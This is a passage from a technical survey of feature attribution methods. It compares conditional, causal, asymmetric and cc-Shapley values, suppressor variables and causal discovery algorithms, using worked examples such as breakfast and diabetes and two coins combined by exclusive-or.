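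where $\ell$ measures the error of a prediction and $f_\varnothing$ is the average prediction. For a classifier that outputs the true probabilities, with the standard cross-entropy error, $v(S)$ is the mutual information between $X_S$ and $Y$. This is the amount by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the target. Each SAGE value is then an average of the information that a feature adds to the various sets of other features. Covert and colleagues show that, with cross-entropy or squared error, the conditional rule turns an optimal model of all the features into an optimal model of any subset. They also state that no other rule does this, but they give no proof.

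However, their algorithm doesn't follow this definition. It samples the missing features marginally to save computation, and they acknowledge that this makes the scores reflect information less and the model's own mechanism more. Someone who runs the standard algorithm on correlated features can't rely on interpreting the scores as mutual information.

Even exact SAGE values don't reliably show which features to keep. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good selection. One problem is that two identical features always get equal SAGE values under the conditional rule, so a developer who keeps the highest-scoring features may keep both, although the second adds nothing.

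### Estimating the conditional distribution

Few datasets contain many patients who match on five or six measurements, so analysts have to estimate what the missing features would be. With $n$ features there are $2^n - 2$ sets $S$ that need an estimate. Four common approaches are:

- Gaussian. The analyst assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with means $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$. Given the known features, the missing ones have mean $\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$, and a similar formula gives their spread.
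- Gaussian copula. The program replaces each value by the normal value of the same rank, samples as above and converts the results back. This allows individual features to be skewed but still assumes a normal pattern of dependence between them.
- Nearest neighbours. The program takes the missing features from training examples and gives each example a weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the patient on the known features. A small $\sigma$ relies on a few close matches, while a very large one weights all examples equally and so returns the marginal rule.
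- Learned surrogate. A second model $g$ learns to predict $f(x)$ with some of the features hidden. Training minimises $(f(x) - g(x_S))^2$, which is smallest on average when $g(x_S)$ equals the conditional expectation.

An error in $v(S)$ shifts attribution from one feature to another. If an estimator puts the average credit score for the applicant's ethnic group at 50 instead of 44, ethnicity gets $-5$ instead of $-8$ and postcode gets $-15$ instead of $-12$. The attributions still sum to $-20$, so a completeness check would not detect the mistake.

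Aas and colleagues measured such errors in simulations where they could calculate the exact conditional values. With ten skewed features, the average error per score was 1.18 for marginal sampling, 0.38 for the Gaussian method and 0.31 for nearest neighbours. The error fell to 0.20 when they used neighbours for sets of up to three known features and the Gaussian method for larger sets, where close matches are rare. Because they took the conditional values as the truth, the figure for marginal sampling mostly reflects the difference between the marginal and conditional definitions. The differences among the other three figures show how much the choice of estimator matters.

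The choice of method can also matter for real decisions. For one customer in a mortgage default model, the same group of features raised the predicted risk the most under the combined method and lowered it the most under marginal sampling. The exact conditional values for that customer are unknown.

Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared many more estimators on simulated data with eight features. Fitting a linear regression to the model's output for each set $S$ worked very well when the model was linear, but badly once the model included products of features. Methods that assumed a normal distribution did best overall, but the simulated features were in fact normally distributed. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values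 for the missing features, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained. Among neural-network methods, Frye and colleagues found a surrogate more accurate than a generative model on all four datasets they tested, though the surrogate needs retraining for each model explained.

Li and Ting (2025), in *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier*, avoid sampling altogether. They consider an attribution valid only if the distribution of the data supports it, which excludes LIME and the usual ways of computing SHAP. Their method, DFAX, needs only a set of real examples and the classifier's predictions for them. The score for feature $s$ is

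$$I(x, s) = p_s(x_s \mid \text{same predicted class}) - p_s(x_s \mid \text{other classes}),$$

so a feature scores highly if its value is common among examples with the same prediction and rare among the others. Suppose the lender rejects everyone in the south and accepts everyone in the north. The second ethnic group makes up 90% of rejected applicants and 10% of accepted ones, so a rejected applicant from that group gets 0.8 for ethnicity and 1 for postcode.

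DFAX is practical when running the classifier takes a lot of computation or its owner restricts access, but it considers each feature separately. If a classifier detects whether exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, each coin shows heads equally often in both classes, so DFAX scores both coins zero. Conditional Shapley values credit both coins. Li and Ting accept that LIME and sampled Shapley values serve a different aim, understanding a model across all possible inputs, but they think this aim has little practical use.

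### Choosing a rule by its use

Chen and colleagues concluded that neither rule is right in general, and they tested two cases that call for different rules. An applicant refused a loan wants to know about the lender's model, so the scores should be "true to the model". A biologist who trains a model to find out which genes affect a disease cares little about that particular model, so the scores should be "true to the data".

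For the credit case, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from the company LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them, in order, with the population average. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they used marginal values. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal Shapley value is exactly the change from setting a feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one entry without affecting the rest, but paying off a debt, for example, may alter several entries at once.

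The biology experiment used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response, calculated as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The model was a Lasso regression, which gives many features a weight of zero and tends to keep only one or a few from a correlated group. Marginal values give no credit to a gene that the regression dropped, even if it was one of the 40. Conditional values share credit among correlated genes, and they recovered more of the 40 genes used to simulate the response.

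But an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. It took seconds to fit, while computing the conditional values took six hours. A biologist can therefore share credit among correlated features through the choice of model instead of the choice of attribution method.

### Different causes, same scores

The biology test was favourable to a causal reading because the simulated response depended only on the genes. In real patients, a gene's activity might correlate with the response because the type of cancer cell affects both. Conditional Shapley values can't distinguish these cases. Their value function, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, depends only on the model and how the features vary together, so any two causal graphs that produce the same data also produce the same scores.

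For the patient whose model output is $4x_2$, the scores for salt and blood pressure are as follows.

| Why salt intake and blood pressure correlate | Conditional values | Causal values |
|---|---|---|
| Salt raises blood pressure | 2 and 4 | 2 and 4 |
| An unrecorded habit affects both | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 |
| High blood pressure makes people eat more salt | 2 and 4 | 0 and 6 |

Heskes and colleagues derived that, for a linear model with two features, the ordinary conditional Shapley values are the same whether the causal structure is a chain, a common cause or a loop in which each feature affects the other.

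Attributions also don't show the direction of the arrows between the features and the target. In the earlier example, people with reading glasses had a stroke risk of 14% and the average was 10%, so ownership gets a score of 4 percentage points in a model that uses only glasses. The score would be the same if glasses caused strokes, or if strokes damaged people's eyesight and led them to buy glasses. SAGE has the same limitation even when computed exactly, because mutual information is symmetric, meaning that glasses carry as much information about strokes as strokes do about glasses.

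Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because all these explanations fit the same distribution. An analyst needs knowledge from outside the data, such as the order in which the features arise. A variant called asymmetric Shapley values uses this order.

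## The view that attributions mislead without causal knowledge

Salt intake and reading glasses both correlate with strokes, whatever the causes of those correlations. But the best model can also require a feature that is independent of the target. Suppose the target $Y$ and the feature $X_2$ are independent, and the other feature is $X_1 = Y - X_2$. Adding the two features gives $Y$ exactly, so the best linear model is $f = X_1 + X_2$, with equal weights. $X_2$ is called a suppressor because it is useless for predicting $Y$ by itself but improves the prediction by canceling the noise in $X_1$.

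*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to argue that attribution scores mislead people who don't know how the data arose. It also describes a disease that is related to blood pressure but equally common at every age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs a patient's age to judge whether her reading is unusual, and age can therefore get a high score. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) mentions a model that predicts epilepsy from activity in one brain region and uses a probe in an unaffected region to remove noise. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out a case in which the best linear classifier gives the suppressor more than twice the weight of the only feature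 related to the class.

The distinction matters for audits. Suppose two groups of job applicants have the same average ability, but an employer's test understates the ability of the second group by 10 points. An accurate model adds 10 points for applicants from that group. A marginal attribution correctly shows that the output depends on the entry for group membership. But this adjustment makes the output unrelated to the group, and an auditor who had it removed would bring back the test's bias. Haufe and colleagues likewise point out that a weight on sex or race doesn't show whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence.

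### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how a suppressor can get a large Shapley value. A patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test, against the doctor's instructions. Her blood glucose is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U,$$

where $C$ is the amount of carbohydrate she ate, $Y$ is 1 if she has diabetes and 0 if not, and $U$ is normal noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the population, 15% have diabetes, and $C$ is normal with mean 60 and standard deviation 25. What people eat for breakfast is independent of whether they have diabetes. The payoff $v(S)$ is the probability of diabetes given the known features, which equals the conditional rule for a perfectly accurate model.

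Suppose that the glucose reading is 125. The calculation needs the probability of diabetes for each set of known features.

1. Breakfast alone reveals nothing about diabetes, so the probability stays at 15%.
2. If only glucose is known, the doctor has to average over possible breakfasts. Readings then have a mean of $85 + 0.4 \times 60 = 109$ without diabetes and 149 with it, and a variance of $0.4^2 \times 25^2 + 10^2 = 200$ in both groups. By Bayes' rule, the odds of diabetes are $\frac{0.15}{0.85} \times e^{-[(125-149)^2 - (125-109)^2]/400} \approx 0.079$, which is a probability of 7.3%.
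3. If both are known, the same rule gives $P(Y=1 \mid G, C) = \sigma\bigl(0.4\,(G - 0.4\,C - 109.3)\bigr)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. This is 99.8% for a patient who ate nothing and less than 0.01% for one with $C = 100$.

| Known about the patient | Probability if $C = 0$ | Probability if $C = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 15% |
| Breakfast | 15% | 15% |
| Glucose | 7.3% | 7.3% |
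| Both | 99.8% | 0.0% |

For the patient who ate nothing, breakfast has a Shapley value of $\tfrac12(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac12(0.998 - 0.073) \approx +0.46$. For the one who ate a lot, it is $\tfrac12(0.15 - 0.15) + \tfrac12(0.000 - 0.073) \approx -0.04$. Glucose has Shapley values of $+0.39$ and $-0.11$ for the same two patients. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

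Breakfast gets all its credit from the orders in which it joins after glucose. Glucose is a collider (diabetes → glucose ← breakfast), and fixing its value makes its two causes dependent. If the reading is 125 and the patient ate nothing, diabetes is the likely explanation. If she ate a lot, the breakfast explains the reading, and there is no reason to suspect diabetes. More data would not remove this effect, because the probabilities in the table are exact.

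### Which scores spare a suppressor

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property. A method has this property if it gives a non-zero score only to features that are statistically associated with the target:

$$e_j \neq 0 \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y,$$

where $e_j$ is the score of feature $X_j$ and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". In other words, a feature that is marginally null must score zero. The requirement is necessary for the uses they have in mind but not sufficient. Reading glasses may get any score under it, since they correlate with strokes without causing them.

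Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that many methods produce for a two-feature classification problem with a suppressor. Gradients, LIME, Integrated Gradients, permutation importance and partial dependence plots all gave importance to the suppressor, as did faithfulness tests. SHAP, LIME and several other methods had done the same in earlier simulations, reported in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

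The result for Shapley values depends on the value function. Wilming and colleagues examined two value functions for the model's output and two based on $R^2$, the share of the target's variance that a linear model explains. The table applies all four to $X_1 = Y - X_2$, assuming that $Y$ and $X_2$ are normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Value function | Score of $X_1$ | Score of the suppressor $X_2$ |
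|---|---|---|
| Output, marginal rule | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| Output, conditional rule | $\tfrac34 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ | $\tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2$ |
| $R^2$, new model for each set | $\tfrac34$ | $\tfrac14$ |
| $R^2$, weights from the full model | 1 | 0 |

Only the last version gives the suppressor no credit, and the same is true in the classification problem. It calculates a set's $R^2$ by multiplying each feature's weight in the full model by its correlation with the target, in standardised units, and adding the products. The suppressor, $X_2$, has zero correlation with $Y$, so it never adds anything to $R^2$. But this calculation also implies that $X_1$ alone explains all the variance in $Y$, when it explains only half, because the suppressor's contribution is credited to $X_1$.

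Later papers summarise the finding in different ways. Haufe and colleagues list Shapley values among the methods that credit suppressors, but note that the value function may matter. Martin and Haufe write that the 2023 paper found no credit for the suppressor, but only in its own example and with a specific approximation. The derivations support both statements, but not the general claim that Shapley values give suppressors no credit, even under the conditional rule.

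### Whether the credit is a mistake

Anyone who wants attributions to describe the program can reply that a non-zero score is correct because the model uses the suppressor. Overwriting the entry for $X_2$ changes the output by the same amount, and a model without $X_2$ predicts $Y$ much worse. Critics of attribution accept part of this. *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2025) describes suppressors as features that are uninformative about the target but which the model uses to remove noise. Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that most attribution methods aim to identify the features a model uses.

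Haufe and colleagues answer that people want more from the scores. Developers want to find faults in models and data, scientists look for new associations, and doctors look for treatments. A radiologist might reject a good model because the scores highlight tissue unrelated to cancer. They also question what it means to "use" a feature that is independent of the output. In the first example, the output equals $Y$, so it is uncorrelated with $X_2$. If someone changed $X_2$ in the world, $X_1$ would change by the opposite amount and the output would stay the same.

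The reply is right about the scores. Even the $+0.46$ for breakfast is useful, since a doctor who sees a reading of 125 should ask whether the patient has eaten. The error is to conclude that breakfast is related to diabetes. Wilming and colleagues argue that people often draw this kind of conclusion when they learn that a feature is "important", but that is a claim about readers, which no derivation can establish.

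It is also unclear how often suppressors distort the scores of real models. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information but could act as a suppressor where it covered the animal. A third version had no watermarks. Five attribution methods gave high scores to the watermarked area of test images, even for networks trained without watermarks. The presence of the watermark in a test image explained more than 45% of the variation in these scores, while whether it was informative in training explained at most 3%. In this experiment, the watermark's visual prominence inflated its scores much more than suppression did.

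### Scoring one feature at a time

A suppressor gets credit only in combination with other features, so a simple remedy is to relate each feature to the output separately. The pattern method does this for linear models. It replaces a feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the output:

$$a_j = \mathrm{Cov}\bigl(X_j, f(X)\bigr).$$

When $X_1 = Y - X_2$, the output is $Y$, so $X_2$ gets $\mathrm{Cov}(X_2, Y) = 0$ and $X_1$ gets the variance of $Y$. Clark and colleagues extended the idea to additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. Their method, PatternGAM, also handles one feature at a time.

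The remedy fails when features predict the target only jointly. In the earlier exclusive-or example, the target equals 1 if exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Each coin alone is independent of the target, so the covariances are zero, as is any other score that measures a single feature's association with the target. A developer who deleted both features because of these scores would reduce the model's accuracy from perfect to chance. The statistical association property has the same weakness, because it requires a score of zero for both coins.

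Gjølbye and colleagues avoid part of this problem with a local version called PatternLocal, which has two steps.

1. A method such as LIME fits a linear model with weights $w$ around the example, giving the approximate output $\tilde y = w^\top x$.
2. PatternLocal takes real examples, weights them by closeness, and scores each feature by $\mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \tilde y)/\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y)$. An optional penalty keeps the estimate stable when there are few examples nearby.

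They use $\tilde y$ instead of the true target because they want to explain the model and not the task.

The test case combines exclusive-or with a suppressor. The class depends on whether two independent signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, have the same sign. The features are $x_1 = s_1 + d$, $x_2 = s_2 - d$ and $x_3 = d$, where $d$ is noise. The function $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ recovers the product $s_1 s_2$. At a point where $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$, its slopes are 2, 1 and $-1$, so a gradient credits the suppressor $x_3$. The features' covariances with $\tilde y$ are 2, 1 and 0, so PatternLocal gives $x_3$ no credit. It credits both interacting features because each signal has an effect in a definite direction near any given point. In a simulation with 2,500 examples, PatternLocal gave $x_3$ almost no importance, unlike LIME, KernelSHAP (the regression version of SHAP) and the gradient.

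The exact zero depends on the covariances of the whole dataset. If the second step uses only examples very close to the point, the features are almost uncorrelated among those examples, and the scores become proportional to the slopes again. The neighbourhood must therefore be small enough for a linear model to fit but large enough to preserve the correlations that reveal the suppressor.

The exclusive-or example also shows why data alone can't establish whether a feature is a joint cause or a suppressor. In the original version, both features cause the target. Suppose instead that the target and the second feature are independent fair coins, and that the first feature equals 1 if exactly one of them shows heads. The three variables have the same joint distribution as before, but now the target and the second feature cause the first, so the second is a pure suppressor. An analyst who wants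 to credit joint causes but not suppressors has to know which version is true.

### Intervening on the other features

Martin and Haufe use a causal graph to make this distinction. When they score a feature, they call the other known features its context. Ordinary Shapley values treat the feature and its context alike, as observations. cc-Shapley, short for causal context Shapley, still observes the feature but sets the context by intervention:

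$$\phi^{cc}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(X_S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S)]\Bigr).$$

An intervention cuts the arrows into the context features, so none of them can act as a collider. Therefore, if nothing in the graph associates a feature with the target, setting the context can't create an association, and the feature scores zero.

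In the diabetes example, setting a patient's glucose to 125 from outside would make the reading independent of both diabetes and breakfast. Her breakfast would then carry no information about diabetes, so breakfast scores 0. Nothing in the graph causes breakfast, so setting it is the same as observing it, and glucose keeps its ordinary Shapley value. For the patient who ate nothing, glucose scores 0.39 and breakfast 0, but the probability of diabetes is 0.85 above average, so the scores no longer satisfy completeness. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating a feature differently from its context. In the same example, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give breakfast a nonzero score, because the entry for breakfast affects the model's output.

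In the two-coin example, cc-Shapley gives different scores for the two causal graphs. Suppose the first feature shows heads and the second shows tails, so the target is 1.

| Causal graph | Ordinary Shapley values | cc-Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Both features cause the target | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and ¼ |
| The target and the second feature cause the first | ¼ and ¼ | ¼ and 0 |

Strictly speaking, the first row breaks the statistical association property, since each feature on its own is independent of the target. Martin and Haufe claim the property only for faithful graphs, and exclusive-or violates faithfulness. This exception is an advantage for anyone interested in joint effects.

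A cc-Shapley value still doesn't measure what would happen if someone changed the feature. In the earlier example with age and reading glasses, knowing that a person owns glasses raises the expected stroke risk from 10% to 14%, but doesn't change it once age is set. Ownership therefore gets a value of $\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12 \times 0 = 2$ percentage points, although glasses have no effect on strokes.

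### How cc-Shapley performed in tests

Martin and Haufe first generated 3,000 random linear systems, each with eight features and a target. In each system, they compared the regression coefficient of one feature alone with its coefficient after adding a second feature as context. When the second feature acted mainly as a collider, observing it usually changed the coefficient greatly, while intervening on it left the coefficient nearly unchanged. They recovered the graphs from the data with an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM. The conditions were ideal for this algorithm, which assumes linear effects and noise that isn't normally distributed. The test shows that the calculation works when its assumptions hold, but provides little evidence about data that violate them.

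Their second test simulated patients' diabetes status, body mass index (BMI) and two measures of blood sugar. BMI raises the risk of diabetes, from 12% at a BMI of 25 to 27% at 35, and both BMI and diabetes raise the two blood measures. But ordinary Shapley values for high BMI were negative, because once the blood measures are known, a high BMI partly explains them and makes diabetes less likely. The cc-Shapley values for high BMI were positive. They equal the score BMI gets on its own, because neither blood measure causes BMI or diabetes. Martin and Haufe chose the equations by hand, so the example proves that such reversals can happen but not that they are common. It is nevertheless more troubling than the breakfast example, because a feature that really causes the disease gets a score with the wrong sign.

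The third test used a dataset of protein concentrations in cells, for which Sachs and colleagues published a causal graph in 2005. The task was to predict the concentration of one protein, PKA, from seven others. High levels of the protein PKC had a slight positive association with PKA, but their ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative. With cc-Shapley, the positive relation remained. Colliders in the published graph plausibly explain the difference, but no one knows the correct scores. Martin and Haufe computed both sets of values on samples from models they had fitted to this graph, so the comparison assumes that the graph is correct.

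cc-Shapley also has practical limits. With eight features, it already requires fitting more than a thousand models, because each feature needs one for every possible context. The theory assumes no hidden common causes, an assumption Martin and Haufe call an oversimplification. It also requires each variable to have a fixed meaning, which rules out raw images, where the same pixel can show an ear in one picture and grass in the next. cc-Shapley describes the target rather than a particular model. Martin and Haufe discuss adding a model's output to the graph as a variable, but note that this would not remove collider bias from ordinary Shapley values.

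The most serious limit is the need for a correct causal graph. An analyst who chooses the wrong graph for the two coins either credits a suppressor or denies credit to a real joint cause.

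## Attribution methods that use a supplied or learned causal graph

cc-Shapley uses a causal graph to score what each feature reveals about the target. Most other graph-based methods explain a model's output, and measure how it would respond if someone changed a feature in the world. A small example makes these methods easy to compare. A model has two normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The model outputs the second feature and ignores the first, so $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. An analyst wants to explain the output at the point $(1, 1)$, which is 1, compared with an average of 0.

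For the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, $v$ is 0 when nothing is known and 1 when the second feature is known, whatever the graph. Only $v(\{1\})$ depends on the graph. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, then setting $X_1$ to 1 raises the average of $X_2$ to 0.8, and the scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.8) = 0.6 .$$

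If $X_2$ causes $X_1$, then setting $X_1$ leaves $X_2$ at its average, so $v(\{1\}) = 0$, and $X_1$ gets a score of 0 and $X_2$ a score of 1. As in the salt and blood pressure example, the scores change only because the graph changes.

Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into two parts. The direct effect is the change in the output when a feature takes its actual value and the distribution of the unknown features stays the same. The indirect effect is the further change when that distribution shifts as a result. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the 0.4 for $X_1$ is entirely indirect and the 0.6 for $X_2$ is entirely direct.

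### Restricting the order of the features

Frye, Rowat and Feige had earlier proposed asymmetric Shapley values, which average only over orders that add causes before their effects. Their method conditions on the known features instead of intervening to set them. If $X_1$ causes $X_2$, the only permitted order starts with $X_1$, so $X_1$ gets 0.8 and $X_2$ gets the remaining 0.2. The table compares the two methods under four explanations of the correlation.

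| Why the features correlate | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| A hidden common cause affects both | 0 and 1 | 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Each affects the other | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.6 |

When $X_1$ and $X_2$ share a hidden common cause, asymmetric values credit $X_1$ even though changing it would not change $X_2$. No arrow between the two features fixes their order, so the method averages over both orders, and observing $X_1$ still gives information about $X_2$. Heskes and colleagues correct this by combining the restricted orders with interventions, which assigns 0 to $X_1$ and 1 to $X_2$.

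When $X_1$ does cause $X_2$, causal knowledge alone isn't enough to choose between 0.4 and 0.8. Both scores give $X_1$ credit for its effect through $X_2$, but they divide that credit differently. Heskes and colleagues suggest that asymmetric scores may suit events with a clear order in time because, according to some psychological theories, people give most of the credit to the root cause. They did not test this with users.

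Restricting the order also makes the scores unstable. In the two-coin example, each coin has a Shapley value of ¼ when the model outputs 1. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first coin to the second, nothing changes in the world or the data. Causal Shapley values stay at ¼ each, but the asymmetric values change to 0 for the first coin and ½ for the second.

The definitions also disagree on real data. Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December 2012, both days with a temperature of about 13 degrees. Marginal Shapley values attributed both predictions almost entirely to temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season. Causal values divided the credit between season and temperature, and so distinguished a cool October day from a mild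 December one. Nobody knows the correct scores, so the comparison only illustrates how the definitions differ.

For these data the analysts had only a partial graph. They assumed that the season affects the weather, but they did not know how temperature, humidity and wind speed affect one another. They therefore used a chain graph, which groups features that the analyst can't order. For each group, the analyst has to say whether hidden common causes or mutual influences explain the correlations. Setting one feature doesn't change the others in its group if the correlations come from hidden common causes, but if they come from mutual influence, the others change as they would if the feature had been observed at that value. Putting all features into one group gives marginal Shapley values if the analyst assumes common causes, and conditional Shapley values if the analyst assumes mutual influence.

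### Crediting the arrows

Shapley Flow, by Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, assigns credit to the arrows in the graph instead of to features. For any cut that separates the graph's sources from the model's output, the credits on the arrows crossing the cut must sum to the change in the output. If $X_1$ is the only source and causes $X_2$, but accounts for only 0.8 of its value, the arrows from $X_1$ to $X_2$ and from $X_2$ to the output still each carry a credit of 1. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* that the method can't isolate the part of a feature that comes from no other feature. An analyst could avoid the problem by adding a separate source for the remaining 0.2.

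Sun and colleagues instead use edge interventions, which fix the value that one arrow transmits and leave the feature's other arrows unchanged. The method averages each arrow's effect over all orders in which the arrows into a feature come before the arrows out of it. A feature's score is the sum of these averages for its outgoing arrows. In the example, fixing the arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and then fixing the arrow from $X_2$ to the output raises it to 1, so $X_1$ scores 0.8 and $X_2$ scores 0.2. Sun and colleagues prefer these scores to 0.4 and 0.6 because setting $X_2$ directly to 1 credits it with a value that came mostly from $X_1$.

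Edge intervention and asymmetric Shapley values can differ when a feature affects the output both directly and through another feature. They also differ for the two coins with the arrow of zero strength. Edge intervention averages over the three possible orders of the arrows and gives the coins 1/6 and 1/3, while asymmetric Shapley values give them 0 and ½. The edge intervention scores are closer to equal, but an arrow with no effect still changes them.

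In a simulation with four features and a neural network, Sun and colleagues report an average error of 6.8 for edge intervention, 19.8 for marginal Shapley values and 58.8 for causal Shapley values. These errors depend heavily on the benchmark, which the researchers built by splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing arrow each, scoring the copies and adding up the results. Scoring a copy is the same as scoring its arrow, so the benchmark follows the edge-based definition, and the errors mostly measure how far the other definitions depart from it.

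Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Integrated Gradients*, apply a similar idea to slopes. Ordinary Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of $(0,0)$, gives the second feature a score of 1 in the running example. Their method first trains a surrogate model $s$ to predict each feature from its causes, which here gives $s(x_1) = 0.8x_1$. It then divides the movement of $x_2$ along the path into an inherited part and a remainder $h = x_2 - s(x_1)$:

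$$\frac{dx_2}{d\alpha} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_1}\frac{dx_1}{d\alpha} + \frac{dh}{d\alpha} = 0.8 + 0.2 .$$

The inherited part goes to $X_1$ and the remainder to $X_2$. The basic version passes credit back along only one arrow, so in a chain of three features where the model uses only the last, the first gets no credit. Michiels and colleagues therefore also offer a version with extra terms for longer paths.

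The method's advantage is speed, because it needs only slopes, not the expected output for many sets of features. Michiels and colleagues applied it to models with thousands of genes, too many for causal Shapley values. In simulated cells with a known network of gene regulation, they tested whether the method ranked the genes that drive the simulation highest. It scored 97.8 on a scale where a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. They also studied real blood cells exposed to the immune protein interferon-β, for which the true network is not known. The method ranked upstream regulators higher than Integrated Gradients did, but it was worse at finding the genes whose activity changed most. This pattern fits the method's purpose, but it is weaker evidence of causal accuracy because one of the comparisons used the same curated network from which the analysts had derived the graph.

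### Explaining the target with interventions

do-Shapley values, which Jung and colleagues introduced in 2022, take the target as the payoff instead of the model's output. The choice can reverse the scores. Suppose that $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and that the target equals $X_1$, while a poor model still outputs $x_2$. Setting $X_2$ does nothing to the target, so the do-Shapley values are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$. The causal Shapley values of the model remain 0.4 and 0.6.

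A feature's do-Shapley value is 0 if setting the feature never changes the target, whatever other features the analyst also sets. Reading glasses therefore get a value of 0, whereas they got 2 percentage points under cc-Shapley, which treats the scored feature as observed rather than set.

*CAGE* (Breuer, Sauter and colleagues, 2024) extends the causal rule to a whole dataset. Like SAGE, it divides the reduction in the model's error among the features, but it sets the known features by intervention. In the running example, with $X_2$ as the target and squared error, $X_1$ gets 0.32 and $X_2$ gets 0.68 when $X_1$ causes $X_2$. When $X_2$ causes $X_1$, $X_1$ gets 0 and $X_2$ gets 1. Breuer and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can hardly expect to infer a complete graph with every confounder, so their method also accepts chain graphs.

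### What data can reveal about the graph

In the running example, no amount of data can determine the direction of the arrow. The joint distribution of the two features is the same whether $X_2$ equals $0.8X_1$ plus independent normal noise with variance 0.36, or $X_1$ equals $0.8X_2$ plus such noise. A hidden common cause can also produce this distribution.

Two causal graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences among the variables. The chain salt → blood pressure → stroke, its reverse, and a graph in which blood pressure causes both salt intake and strokes are equivalent because the only independence each implies is that between salt and strokes given blood pressure. If hidden causes are excluded, the collider diabetes → glucose ← breakfast is not Markov equivalent to any other graph of the same three variables.

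The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, uses these patterns to infer a graph.

1. It starts with a line between every pair of variables.
2. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either by themselves or given some set of others.
3. It finds colliders and turns the lines into them into arrows.
4. It adds any further arrows that follow, for example because the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

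Some lines may remain without a direction, so the result can represent several graphs. PC assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes. The two coins violate faithfulness, so PC would remove every line between them and the target.

Stronger assumptions can determine the causal direction. LiNGAM assumes linear effects, no hidden common causes and independent, non-normal noise. For example, let $X_1$ be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let $X_2 = 0.8X_1 + 0.6E$, where $E$ is another random $+1$ or $-1$. The correlation is again 0.8. Subtracting $0.8X_1$ from $X_2$ leaves $0.6E$, which does not depend on $X_1$. In the other direction, subtracting $0.8X_2$ from $X_1$ leaves a remainder of size 0.12 when $X_2$ is $\pm1.4$ and 0.84 when $X_2$ is $\pm0.2$. Because this remainder depends on $X_2$, $X_1$ must be the cause under LiNGAM's assumptions. If $X_1$ and $E$ were normal, the remainder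 would be independent of the subtracted variable in both directions, and the test could not identify the cause.

An analyst can also infer causal direction from a nonlinear effect if the noise is additive and meets some further conditions. The analyst can rarely verify these assumptions from the data alone. Knowing which feature came first, or running an experiment, is more reliable.

### Causal SHAP and FADO

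In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) infer the graph before computing the scores. They run the PC algorithm and then IDA, which estimates the effects implied by each graph compatible with PC's output. The learned graph determines how missing features respond to known ones. The method then multiplies each feature's score by its share of the total estimated effect on the target, and rescales the results so that they sum to the prediction minus the average prediction.

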